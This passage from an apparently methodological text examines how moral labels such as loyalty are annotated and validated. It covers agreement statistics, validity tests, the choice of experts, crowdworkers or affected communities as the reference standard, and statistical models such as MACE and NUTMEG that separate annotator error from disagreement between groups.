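A narrow group may agree because its members see the world in similar ways. Of the seven annotators in the moral outrage project who answered a survey, none placed themselves at the political centre or to the right of it. The project defined moral outrage as anger at people who violate ethical values, so annotators had to decide whether a comment invoked a value or was merely abusive. People with similar politics will probably draw that line in similar places. The five annotators of the four-language dataset were all graduate students and, as a group, leaned liberal. Its Portuguese tweets date from the day Jair Bolsonaro's justice minister resigned, and whether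 he betrayed the president or was loyal to the country is partly a political question. The two annotators who labelled these tweets came from different regions and racial groups, but their agreement gives little indication of whether a Bolsonaro supporter would find loyalty in the same tweets.

Finally, agreement may be high because a team removed the items on which people disagreed. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 scenarios for testing models' moral judgment. In the sections on justice, duties and commonsense morality, they kept short scenarios only if at least four of five crowdworkers agreed. Character traits needed all three votes, and longer stories from Reddit needed 95% of the votes. Annotators in India later matched 93.9% of the labels on the commonsense test items they checked. But English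 speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain had already agreed on these items, and the researchers had avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases and warned against using ETHICS for questions on which people disagree significantly, so the filter suits their purpose. But agreement on the items that passed it doesn't show that people would agree about duties or virtues in ordinary text. The filter also lets some disputed items through by chance. If a population is evenly split over a scenario, at least four of five randomly chosen people will give the same answer 37.5% of the time.

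Researchers still use ETHICS, for instance in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), and still filter data in similar ways. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) took ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, the source of the dog post, and kept only those where annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the relevant moral rule. This removed 42 dilemmas in which annotators did not agree about one or both actions.

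### The further evidence a loyalty label needs

A team needs evidence beyond agreement to find out whether the annotators are all responding to loyalty. Measurement theory distinguishes several kinds, and each suggests a test.

| Kind of evidence | A test for a loyalty label | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Content: the definition covers the whole construct and nothing else | Experts compare the manual with the theory | The manual covers country and team but leaves out family |
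| Convergent: another measure of the same construct gives similar results | A second team ranks pairs of texts by how much loyalty they express | The rankings barely match the labels |
| Discriminant: the label does not merely track something else | A model tries to predict the label from topic and length alone | The model predicts it almost perfectly |
| Predictive: the label forecasts what the construct should forecast | Researchers tag football fans' posts and see who still attends after a losing season | Fans with loyalty tags leave as often as others |
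| Structural: the label relates to other labels as the theory expects | Researchers check which foundations loyalty appears with | Loyalty goes with care but never with authority |

One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees ran a content test by asking people who knew the relevant theories to rate every label in the codebook for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory. Eight of the ten interviewees did a less formal check, looking through some labels to see whether they seemed right, but teams usually don't record such checks.

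In a convergent test, the second measure has to capture what the label is meant to describe. In their Facebook study, Kennedy and colleagues found no link between people's use of loyalty words and their own concern for loyalty. That result doesn't count against a label meant only to describe what a text expresses, which has to be compared with another reading of the text. Harvey and colleagues consider such comparisons nearly impossible with existing datasets, because teams seldom define their concepts in compatible ways. They cite a review of datasets on negation, a much simpler concept than loyalty, which found that a third had no annotation guidelines.

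In a discriminant test, Li and colleagues tried to predict their gratitude score from features they considered irrelevant. Length and style explained about 2% of its variance, but topic features explained 78%. They take this as evidence that the score largely tracks things other than gratitude. However, the topic features come from word counts, and people express gratitude with words such as "thanks". Anyone testing a loyalty label this way should decide beforehand whether "my team forever" counts as topic or as evidence of loyalty.

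Li and colleagues also suggest checking an outcome that the label should not predict. If loyalty tags predict equally well which fans keep attending and which own a car, they may be measuring income. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees regarded labels as valid if they could train an accurate model on them. That test is much easier to pass, because a model can learn a shared keyword at least as easily as loyalty.

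The structural test comes from the theory. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* describes loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" foundations, concerned with the group, and care and fairness as "individualizing" ones. In the English tweets of Trager and colleagues' hate speech dataset, loyalty and authority shared more vocabulary with each other than with other categories, which fits this grouping. But in the Portuguese tweets, loyalty was separate from the other virtues, and the categories closest to it included betrayal and cheating. Neither result is strong evidence. One person trained in the theory labelled all the English tweets, and may have reproduced what the training taught. Also, as with Schwartz's circle, a pattern in what people care about need not appear in individual texts.

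### An audit of 17 measures

Li and colleagues checked how often researchers report this kind of evidence. They coded 17 papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose measures of social concepts such as ideology, hate and solidarity, and rated each "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven criteria. Eleven papers received a "yes" for reliability. Only one, a paper on how teachers take up what students say, received a "yes" for convergent validity, and it was also the only one to receive a "yes" for predictive validity. No paper received a "yes" for discriminant validity.

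The Twitter moral foundations corpus by Hoover and colleagues is one of the 17. It received a "yes" for basing its categories on a theory, for its guidelines and training, and for reliability. It received a "partial" for convergent validity, because nobody had compared the labels with an independent measure of moral foundations. It also received a "partial" for discriminant validity, because the categories have different definitions but the researchers did not test whether labels depended on topic or style. It received a "no" for predictive validity and for handling confounders (other factors that could explain the results).

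A paper gets a "yes" for reliability if it reports a chance-corrected statistic, even a poor one. This corpus gets a "yes" although its lowest kappa is below zero. The "no" for predictive validity is easier to defend, since Hoover and colleagues only tested whether classifiers could reproduce the corpus's own labels.

The audit covers only what papers report. Li and colleagues leave coding by several independent raters to future work, so nobody knows how far another coder would agree with their verdicts. They also mainly criticize using the distance between numerical representations of texts to measure something like novelty, and that criticism doesn't carry over directly to labels from human readers.

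### Finding the source of a problem

How to fix wrong labels depends on why they are wrong. Harvey and colleagues distinguished five sources of problems, based on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and their ten interviews. The examples below apply their scheme to the dog post.

| Source | Example | Remedy in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | Somebody skims the post and misses the promise | Retrain annotators, give them feedback, or filter them |
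| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | The manual doesn't say whether one relative counts as a group | Improve the instructions or refine the categories |
| Impossibility: the data leave the answer open | The label asks what the grandfather wanted, and the post doesn't say | Reprocess or filter the data |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | Annotators differ over how far a promise binds somebody with an allergy | Improve the instructions or refine the categories |
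| Identity: the annotator is not from the intended population | The team wants dog owners' views, but a language model answers | Filter annotators |

Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay the annotators, although widespread disagreement more often points to unclear instructions or insufficient data. Letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label helps distinguish unclear instructions from insufficient data. Asking the same people again after some time helps distinguish differences in outlook from random error.

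Two of the remedies can recreate problems from earlier in this section. Filtering out items that nobody can settle leaves an easier set, as in ETHICS. In a descriptive project, rewriting the instructions until annotators stop differing about promises removes the disagreement it was meant to record. One interviewee, who labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, described a similar trade-off. The team switched from single sentences to longer exchanges to raise agreement. It then counted a stereotype once even if the court had heard it three times, although repetition makes a stereotype more powerful.

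Teams usually look for a cause when they see disagreement. If everyone misreads loyalty in the same way, the agreement figures give the team no reason to consult the table.

### Same verdicts, different principles

Machidon and colleagues tested whether agreement on a moral verdict comes with agreement on the reasons. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five sections, and collected new verdicts from people and seven language models. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which the researchers classed as frontier models, matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items. The original ETHICS filter had already removed the most disputed scenarios, which accounts for some of this agreement.

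Judges who considered an action in the commonsense section wrong could also pick one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. The study measures overlap as the number of principles both judges picked divided by the number at least one of them picked. If one judge picks avoiding harm and keeping promises and the other picks only avoiding harm, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap between people and models was 0.350.

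The overlap among the human annotators was only 0.420, so most of the gap between the models' 0.350 and a perfect score also exists between people. The study's other sets of reasons show a similar pattern. The contrast between 0.350 and 88% is therefore weak evidence that the models reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons.

| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Between frontier models |
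|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duty items | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Status of the excuse, duty items | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason, justice items | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

In every row, the figure for people and models is between 83% and 89% of the figure for people alone. The figure for people and models pools all seven models, including four open ones that matched the majority verdict less often, so 0.350 isn't the overlap for the three models that scored 88%.

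The gap is small, but it probably isn't all noise. In the last two rows, judges chose a single answer, so a model that always gave the most popular human answer would match a randomly chosen person at least as often as two people match each other. The frontier models were more consistent with one another than the people were, yet the pooled models matched people less often than people matched each other. Some of the shortfall may come from the open models, which were less consistent than the people in both rows.

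The study's better evidence is how often each group chose each reason, because individual quirks partly cancel out in these totals. When classifying excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9% of the time), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The toll booth answer fits this pattern. For duty items, people chose promise-keeping more often than any other principle (26.9%), and the models chose it much less. These differences are large, but five annotators from a broadly Central European background are weak evidence of how humans reason. The study also compares the reasons that models state, which may not be the ones that produced their verdicts.

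The human figures alone show that agreement on a verdict does not imply shared reasons. Across the five sections, pairs of people gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time, but their explanations of what was wrong with an action had far less in common. A dataset with only the verdicts would not show this difference. Such a dataset could still support a label such as "wrong", but not one such as "breaks a promise", which is meant to record the principle behind the verdict.

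### The reply that unreliable labels cannot be valid

A defender of agreement scores can accept all of this and still insist that labels have to be reliable before they can be valid. If two readers can't agree on which posts express loyalty, their labels can hardly be good measures of it. There is a mathematical result behind this reply, which Li and colleagues trace to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Write a label as $X = T_X + E_X$, a stable part plus random error, and a criterion (independent evidence that the label should match) as $Y = T_Y + E_Y$. The reliability $r_{XX}$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from $T_X$, and likewise for $Y$. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, only the stable parts move together, while the errors add variance to both sides:

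$$\operatorname{corr}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}(T_X,T_Y)\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}} \;\le\; \sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$$

This ceiling is called the attenuation bound. If loyalty labels have a reliability of 0.40 and the criterion has one of 0.80, their correlation can't exceed 0.57, even if both measure the same thing. The bound holds, and low agreement therefore limits validity, when the label describes a property of the text that is the same for every reader and the annotators' errors are independent. Li and colleagues advise reporting the reliability of the human labels whenever a paper compares a measure with them. The bound supports this advice, because a weak correlation may come from noisy labels rather than a bad measure.

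The ceiling depends on the reliability of the score that the team actually uses. The average of $k$ annotators has a reliability of $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, where $r$ is the reliability of one. Averaging five annotators with individual reliabilities of 0.40 gives a reliability of 0.77, which raises the ceiling from 0.57 to 0.78. A team can't simply use kappa as $r$, because kappa also depends on how common the label is. A label can also fall well below its ceiling. The annotators at the start of this section correlated at 0.90 with each other, so their labels could have correlated with loyalty at up to 0.95, but the actual correlation was 0.45.

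The reply fails when people differ in a stable way. Replace the shared extra in the earlier model with a personal reading $d_{ij}$, the way annotator $j$ consistently sees text $i$:

$$x_{ij} = c_i + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Suppose the common part accounts for 30% of the variance, personal readings for 60% and random slips for 10%. Two people's answers will correlate at 0.30, while one person's answers will correlate at 0.90 with their answers when asked again later. Suppose also that the criterion is what each annotator would do in the poster's place, and that researchers could measure it perfectly. Using agreement between people as the reliability puts a ceiling of 0.55 on the labels' correlation with this criterion. Using each person's own consistency raises the ceiling to 0.95, which the labels could reach. The lower ceiling is wrong for this purpose because it counts every personal reading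 as noise.

Which reliability to use therefore depends on what the label means. If "loyalty" means that the post meets the manual's definition, personal readings are errors and the lower ceiling applies. If it means that this annotator thinks loyalty should count here, the personal reading is part of what the label measures, so two annotators can label the dog post differently and both labels can be valid.

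The bound can also fail in the opposite direction, because the correlation can exceed the ceiling when the errors in the two measures are related. Suppose the same annotators tag the posts and supply the criterion, and the word "family" raises both measures. If loyalty and the shared keyword each account for half the variance in both, the reliabilities with respect to loyalty are 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.50. The observed correlation is 1, which would look like excellent validation even though half of it comes from the keyword.

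Teams could learn a lot by asking annotators to label some texts twice, but very few do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language processing research. There is no agreed interval between the two rounds, and the results need interpretation. Annotators may repeat an answer because they remember it, or because they misread the manual the same way both times. They may change an answer because they have learned something. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' annotators were still finding new difficulties with the definitions weeks after they started. But if each annotator gives the same answer both times and they still disagree with each other about the dog post, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and the team has to decide whose reading the label should record.

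## Choosing experts, crowdworkers or affected communities as the reference

A reference standard is the set of people or judgments that a team scores a label or classifier against. Codebook experts, moral philosophers, crowdworkers and the people a text is about can all serve as the reference, and they often give different answers. Each group has authority over a different kind of claim, so the best reference depends on the label.

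| Reference | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trained coders | Whether a text meets the codebook's definition | Whether the definition is a good one |
| Moral philosophers | Whether an argument holds together and overlooks something relevant | What people believe, or how a remark feels to its target |
| A broad sample of a population | What that population thinks | Whether the population is right |
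| Affected people | Whether a remark demeans or harms them | What everyone else thinks |

A survey of a representative sample is nearly conclusive evidence of what a population thinks, because people's honest answers are what the label describes. Affected people know the harm from experience, but they can still be wrong about it. They can take offence at a harmless remark, or get so used to a demeaning one that they no longer notice it.

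Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. People with medical training should label medical questions, whereas labels for a community's norms should reflect the views of all its members. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as a form of expertise, and they want teams to choose a point on the spectrum openly. A team that takes a majority vote by default has still chosen to give equal weight to everyone who happened to sign up.

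### Experts compared with students and crowdworkers

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,503 German text passages. The researchers were looking for "moralizations", which use a value to back a demand, but most of the passages mention a value without using it to argue for anything. A call to give up meat because animals suffer is a moralization, but a neutral report on research into child poverty is not.

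Five people and five language models judged whether the same 150 passages contained moralizations, using the same detailed instructions. Three of the people were experts. The project lead had worked on the project for more than two years, and two doctoral researchers had worked on it for more than one. The other two were student assistants who had worked on it for a few months. The students found moralizations in 23% to 24% of the passages, the experts in 38% on average, and the models in 59%. The experts agreed with one another more than any other group did.

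Becker and colleagues think that people new to the project use an everyday idea of moralizing that is narrower than the project's definition. If so, the experts are the right reference for whether a passage meets that definition. But they belong to the team that wrote it, so their agreement gives no reason to think that ordinary German readers would consider the same passages moralizing. The experts' labels also did not fully match those in their own corpus, where 73 of the 150 passages (49%) are labelled as moralizations, partly because experts had rechecked test passages first labelled neutral.

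With enough training, students can come close to experts. In *Changes in European Solidarity Before and During COVID-19* (2021), experts sorted tweets by whether they expressed solidarity, with an average kappa of 0.69 for three categories and 0.64 for four. After three rounds of training, most students had a kappa of 0.6 to 0.7 with the experts' standard for three categories and 0.5 to 0.6 for four. The experts' averages include early rounds with low agreement, so their agreement by the end was probably higher than the students'.

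Experts are less helpful with the hardest texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares subject experts, attentive non-experts, crowdworkers and language models. On texts that divided the models, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60%, and the other groups' agreement fell similarly. A team that asks one expert to decide the label for such a text may get only one side of a dispute among experts. Studies with a single expert can't detect this disagreement. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares students, crowdworkers and a language model, one person supplied all the expert labels.

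A gap between experts and crowdworkers can also look larger than it is. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies to people in distress that the typical expert considered dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. The paper suggests that crowdworkers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to context. But the 48% includes conversations where only one crowdworker disagreed with the typical expert. If three crowdworkers rated each conversation and each independently had a 20% chance of misreading it, at least one would do so 49% of the time.

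Crowdworkers' low agreement may also stem more from their working conditions than from a lack of expertise. For *Annotator in the Loop*, the project with weekly discussions, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues interviewed candidates and asked them to explain their labels aloud before hiring them. Each group then had three 90-minute training sessions, where annotators could help revise the definitions. The groups labelled 11,973 news comments. For the five qualities that the researchers could compare with an earlier crowdsourced dataset, alpha was 0.248 higher on average. The gain was largest for curiosity (from 0.193 to 0.625) and smallest for constructiveness (from 0.314 to 0.435).

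The discussions may not fully explain the higher alphas. The researchers had used a model to select comments likely to show the qualities, which could also have affected alpha because it depends on how common a label is. In two pilot studies with 40 crowdworkers each, revising the definitions had already raised the range of alphas from 0.09–0.25 to 0.12–0.43 without any meetings. The annotators' accounts are better evidence of what the discussions added. One said that an Asian-American background and time abroad helped with comments about Hawaii and Japan. Another struggled with comments on Canadian politics and Catholic teaching. Annotators can share such knowledge in a weekly meeting if someone in the group has it.

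### The dispute over moral expertise

Unlike a doctor's diagnosis, a philosopher's verdict that someone should have kept a promise can't be proved wrong by a later test. People who still favor using philosophers as the reference cite their skill with distinctions, such as the one between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. A philosopher can notice that an argument ignores this distinction without taking a side on its conclusion.

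For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for scoring how language models reason about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and another expert reviewed each set. To check that the criteria did not favour one answer, two groups of experts wrote essays of about 500 words defending opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two groups' essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result supports using philosophers to judge the quality of reasoning without favouring a particular conclusion.

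The same scores also show how much philosophers differ. These essays were meant to be high-quality work, but scored well below the maximum of 1 because their writers left out much of what other philosophers had put on their lists. The length limit probably explains some of these omissions. Two experts who checked whether models' answers met the criteria agreed with a kappa of 0.75, which suggests that the criteria are clear enough to apply. This agreement doesn't show whether another philosopher would have chosen the same criteria and weights.

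In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that many of the benchmark's criteria are too narrow. The benchmark's instructions ask for points that most good answers would include, not points tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had a language model check 11,450 criteria against that rule, and language models rewrote the 44% that failed. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original scores underestimated the models, but making any test easier raises scores. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, slightly above the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. The rewrite also partly replaced the philosophers' standard with one written by language models.

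Agreement among philosophers may also come from shared training. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while amplifying the biases they share. Of the 53 experts behind *MoReBench*, 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada. People who studied the same authors may agree about which considerations matter, and a tradition that puts more emphasis on duties to parents might add others. Doctors share their training too, but they can check what they learned against what happens to patients. Philosophers have a comparable check only for logic, since the validity of an argument doesn't vary by country. Their authority is therefore strongest on whether a conclusion follows, weaker on which considerations to include, and weakest on how much each should count.

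The public could judge moral reasoning instead. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had 590 people compare pairs of answers to 12 moral scenarios. The answers came from six language models and from people who were not philosophers. The raters judged five aspects of the reasoning, such as how well each answer identified the morally important features. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any aspect. On average, 72% of raters preferred the more popular answer in a pair. That is a modest consensus, because if eight raters chose at random, the more popular answer would get 64% of the votes on average.

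Kilov and colleagues object to treating popular verdicts as the standard for moral competence. They argue by analogy that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics problems, mistakes included, would not be good at mathematics. The same objection applies to a popular vote on which reasoning is better, though such a vote does show which answers people find convincing. That matters to anyone designing an adviser that people will listen to.

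Crowdworkers are also often a narrow group. In that experiment, 69% of the raters lived in the United States or Canada. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site, are disproportionately white and young. If a project doesn't limit how many items one person can label, the fastest workers may also supply most of the data. A team that wants to know what a population thinks has to recruit a sample of that population and limit how many items each person labels.

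### Who speaks for a community

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared how disabled people and toxicity classifiers rate ableist comments, which demean disabled people. The study collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist, and had 130 disabled people rate up to ten each. They gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07 out of 10, while three widely used classifiers averaged 2.46. For a label such as "demeans disabled people", the disabled raters are the better reference, and a team that relied on the classifiers would underestimate how toxic such comments are.

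The disabled raters gave differing scores, with a standard deviation of 1.93, although some of that spread comes from differences between the comments. "Disabled people" is also a very broad group, and being blind, for example, gives a rater no special insight into a joke about sign language. Of the 170 disabled participants in the project as a whole, 32% were blind or had low vision and 15% were deaf or hard of hearing.

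In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) draw on feminist philosophy to argue that better insight comes from a standpoint, an understanding that people develop by thinking critically with others about the oppression a group faces and by resisting it. Most people with such a standpoint are members of the group, but not all members have one, and outsiders can acquire it. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore advise teams to work with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, instead of only recruiting more annotators from the right demographic.

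Community leaders and activists may hold views that many members reject, so a team's choice of spokespeople partly determines the answer it gets. The community experts in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) were Black and Latino men and women from Chicago affiliated with violence prevention programmes. They knew the neighbourhoods where the tweets came from, which outsiders did not. But somebody who works to prevent violence may read a threatening tweet differently from a teenager on the same street. The project collected two labels from community members and two from trained social work students for every tweet, so a team with this design can at least see where these two groups differ.

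### Making the choice of reference explicit

One response to these problems is to state whose votes count and by how much. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The software repeatedly draws juries that fit that description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

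Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the composition of juries for classifying toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and this changed 14% of the classifications. The model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. However, the jurors never see the comment themselves, so if a dataset has very few non-binary annotators, giving them 31.5 times as many seats means relying on predictions about the same few people. Making each group's weight explicit also doesn't show that the weight is right, although it does allow critics to challenge it specifically.

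A team can also report a separate score for each reference instead of merging them. Chiu and colleagues do this with ethical theories, using a companion set of 150 scenarios whose criteria follow one of five theories at a time. Models averaged 65.9 on Kantian reasoning, which centres on duty, but 56.7 on contractarian reasoning, which bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement. One combined score would have hidden that difference. Separate scores suit research and audits, but a moderator has to make a single decision about whether to delete a comment.

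Fazelpour and Fleisher prefer deliberation, in which people with different backgrounds exchange reasons before the team settles on a label. An annotator who is the only one to recognise a coded insult looks like an outlier if everyone votes alone, but can explain the insult to the others in a discussion. Discussion can also pressure people to conform, and it can't supply views that no participant holds. *Annotator in the Loop* had no known conservatives, so its meetings could not show how conservatives would read the comments. Recording everyone's vote and reasons before and after the discussion helps a team tell whether people changed their votes because they were persuaded or because they felt pressured.

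### A worked choice: "disrespectful to elders"

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company that runs a messaging service for care homes and families wants a classifier to tag posts that are disrespectful to elders. It asks two trained coders, a representative national sample, and a panel of 40 people over 70 to judge 100 posts.

One post reads, "At dinner I told my grandfather, with everyone listening, that he'd got the story wrong." Both coders tag it as disrespect because the codebook lists correcting an older relative in public. The majority label is "no" in the national sample, where 28% find the post disrespectful, and "yes" on the panel, where 26 of the 40 members do.

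Across the 100 posts, the classifier uses the tag 30 times.

| Reference | Posts it tags | Tags it shares with the classifier | Posts the classifier misses | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained coders | 32 | 27 | 5 | 92% | 0.81 |
| National sample (majority) | 20 | 17 | 3 | 84% | 0.58 |
| Panel over 70 (majority) | 48 | 26 | 22 | 74% | 0.47 |

The kappa of 0.81 is the right figure for a researcher who wants to know how often posts break the codebook's rules. A sociologist studying public opinion should use the national sample, and should keep the 28% instead of turning it into a "no". The company wants to spare its older users demeaning remarks, so it should use the panel, even though the classifier scores worst against it. The most important result for the company is that the classifier misses 22 posts, almost half of those the panel objects to. More training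 on the coders' labels would not help much, because the classifier already reproduces them well. The company needs to go through those 22 posts with panel members and revise the codebook.

The company also has to compare answers between the communities on the panel. The panel has 20 members from each of two communities. In the first, 18 consider the dinner post disrespectful, but in the second only 8 do, so the pooled "yes" is wrong for most people in the second community. The company could tag a post whenever a majority in either community objects, and accept that it will flag some ordinary family teasing. Or it could apply each community's own standard in the care homes where its members live, which would require a separate score for each community and a decision about homes where both live together.

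## Separating annotator error from disagreement between groups

On the invented panel of people over 70, one community mostly found the dinner post disrespectful and the other mostly didn't. The split was easy to see with 20 people from each community. Most datasets have only a handful of labels per post, and some of those come from people who were tired, misread the post or clicked at random to finish sooner. If two of five annotators don't tag the dog post as loyalty, we can't tell from that post alone whether they made a mistake or belong to a group that reads such posts differently. Statistical models use the same people's labels on many other posts to distinguish mistakes from group differences. The results depend heavily on how many correct labels the model allows each post to have.

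### Models with one true label per item

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their model gives each annotator $j$ a confusion matrix $e_j$, in which $e_j[k,c]$ is the probability that the annotator answers $k$ when the true label is $c$. If $p_c$ is the share of items whose true label is $c$, the probability that item $i$ has true label $c$ is

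$$P(z_i = c \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; p_c \prod_j e_j[y_{ij},\,c]$$

Nobody knows the matrices or the true labels, so the procedure begins with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates the matrices from these labels, re-estimates the labels from the matrices, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

A matrix can describe an annotator who is careless in only one direction. Suppose an annotator tags 95% of loyal posts as loyalty, but also 30% of other posts. Their "yes" multiplies the odds of loyalty by only about 3 (0.95/0.30), while their "no" multiplies the odds against it by 14 (0.70/0.05).

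MACE, from Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, replaces the matrix with a single competence parameter $\theta_j$ and a guessing habit $\xi_j$. With probability $\theta_j$ the annotator attends to the item and gives the true label. Otherwise the annotator picks a label according to the guessing habit, regardless of the item:

$$P(y_{ij}=a \mid T_i=t) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

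MACE assumes that attentive annotators always give the correct label. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but accept it because a model with few parameters is less likely to fit chance patterns. On three language tasks with expert answers, the competence estimates from the best version of MACE had correlations of 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' actual accuracy. Each annotator's average kappa with the others was a weaker measure of accuracy, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.80.

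Those tasks had answers that experts could settle. Now suppose that three annotators from group A tag the dog post as loyalty and two from group B don't. Each attends with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses evenly between yes and no, so each gives the true label with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the post has one true label and both labels are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.9^3 \times 0.1^2}{0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2} = 0.90$$

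In this model, an attentive annotator always gives the true answer, so if the truth is yes, both people in group B must have been guessing. Allowing for the 10% chance that the truth is no, the probability that each of them was guessing is 91%, compared with 20% for each person in group A.

If the groups often disagree, group B's labels will count for less even on posts where they agree. Suppose group B reads 30% of posts differently from group A, annotators in both groups mislabel 10% of posts by their own group's reading, and the model treats group A's reading as the truth. Group B's annotators will then differ from that truth on 34% of posts ($0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1$). If guesses are split evenly between the two labels, this corresponds to a competence of 0.32, although group B's annotators are as attentive as everyone else. Confusion matrices don't prevent this. If group B thinks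 that a promise to one relative isn't group loyalty, the matrices will record its members as missing many posts about loyalty.

Teams also use such scores to remove annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on two datasets with known spammers. In the first, 123 people judged chatbot conversations for safety, and 19 of them were spammers. The second was a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their work, including 40 spammers. On the crowdworker survey, no method of removing low scorers classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety data, MACE helped as long as it removed fewer than 10% of the annotators. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed, so the paper recommends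 removing fewer than 5% of annotators this way.

Filtering annotators by agreement is especially risky when moral labels are rare. An annotator who clicks "no" on every post can agree with colleagues more often than a careful annotator who has an unusual view of loyalty. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the biggest outlier always raises the agreement score, and that a team could keep removing people until only one annotator is left.

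### Giving each group its own true label

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed one assumption in MACE. An item no longer has a single true label $T_i$ but a label $T_{ik}$ for each group $k$, and attentive annotators give the label of their own group. The rest of the model stays the same, including the competence parameter and the guessing habit. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a group's label is

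$$P(T_{ik}=t \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \prod_{j \in k}\big(\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(y_{ij})\big)$$

The product now covers only the annotators in group $k$. For the dog post, this gives

$$P(T_A=\text{yes}) = \frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3+0.1^3} = 0.999, \qquad P(T_B=\text{no}) = \frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2} = 0.988$$

| | One shared truth | A truth for each group |
|---|---|---|
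| Label for group A | Yes (0.90) | Yes (0.999) |
| Label for group B | Yes (0.90) | No (0.988) |
| Chance that each person in A was guessing | 20% | 11% |
| Chance that each person in B was guessing | 91% | 12% |

The votes are identical in both columns. Group B's annotators look careless in the first and attentive in the second because of an assumption the researcher chose.

Each annotator in NUTMEG belongs to one group, and the groups' labels have separate starting probabilities, so the equations don't connect the groups. Fitting NUTMEG therefore amounts to fitting MACE separately within each group, except when NUTMEG fills in a label for a group that has no annotators on an item. The larger group's labels don't improve the estimates for a small group, even on posts where everyone agrees.

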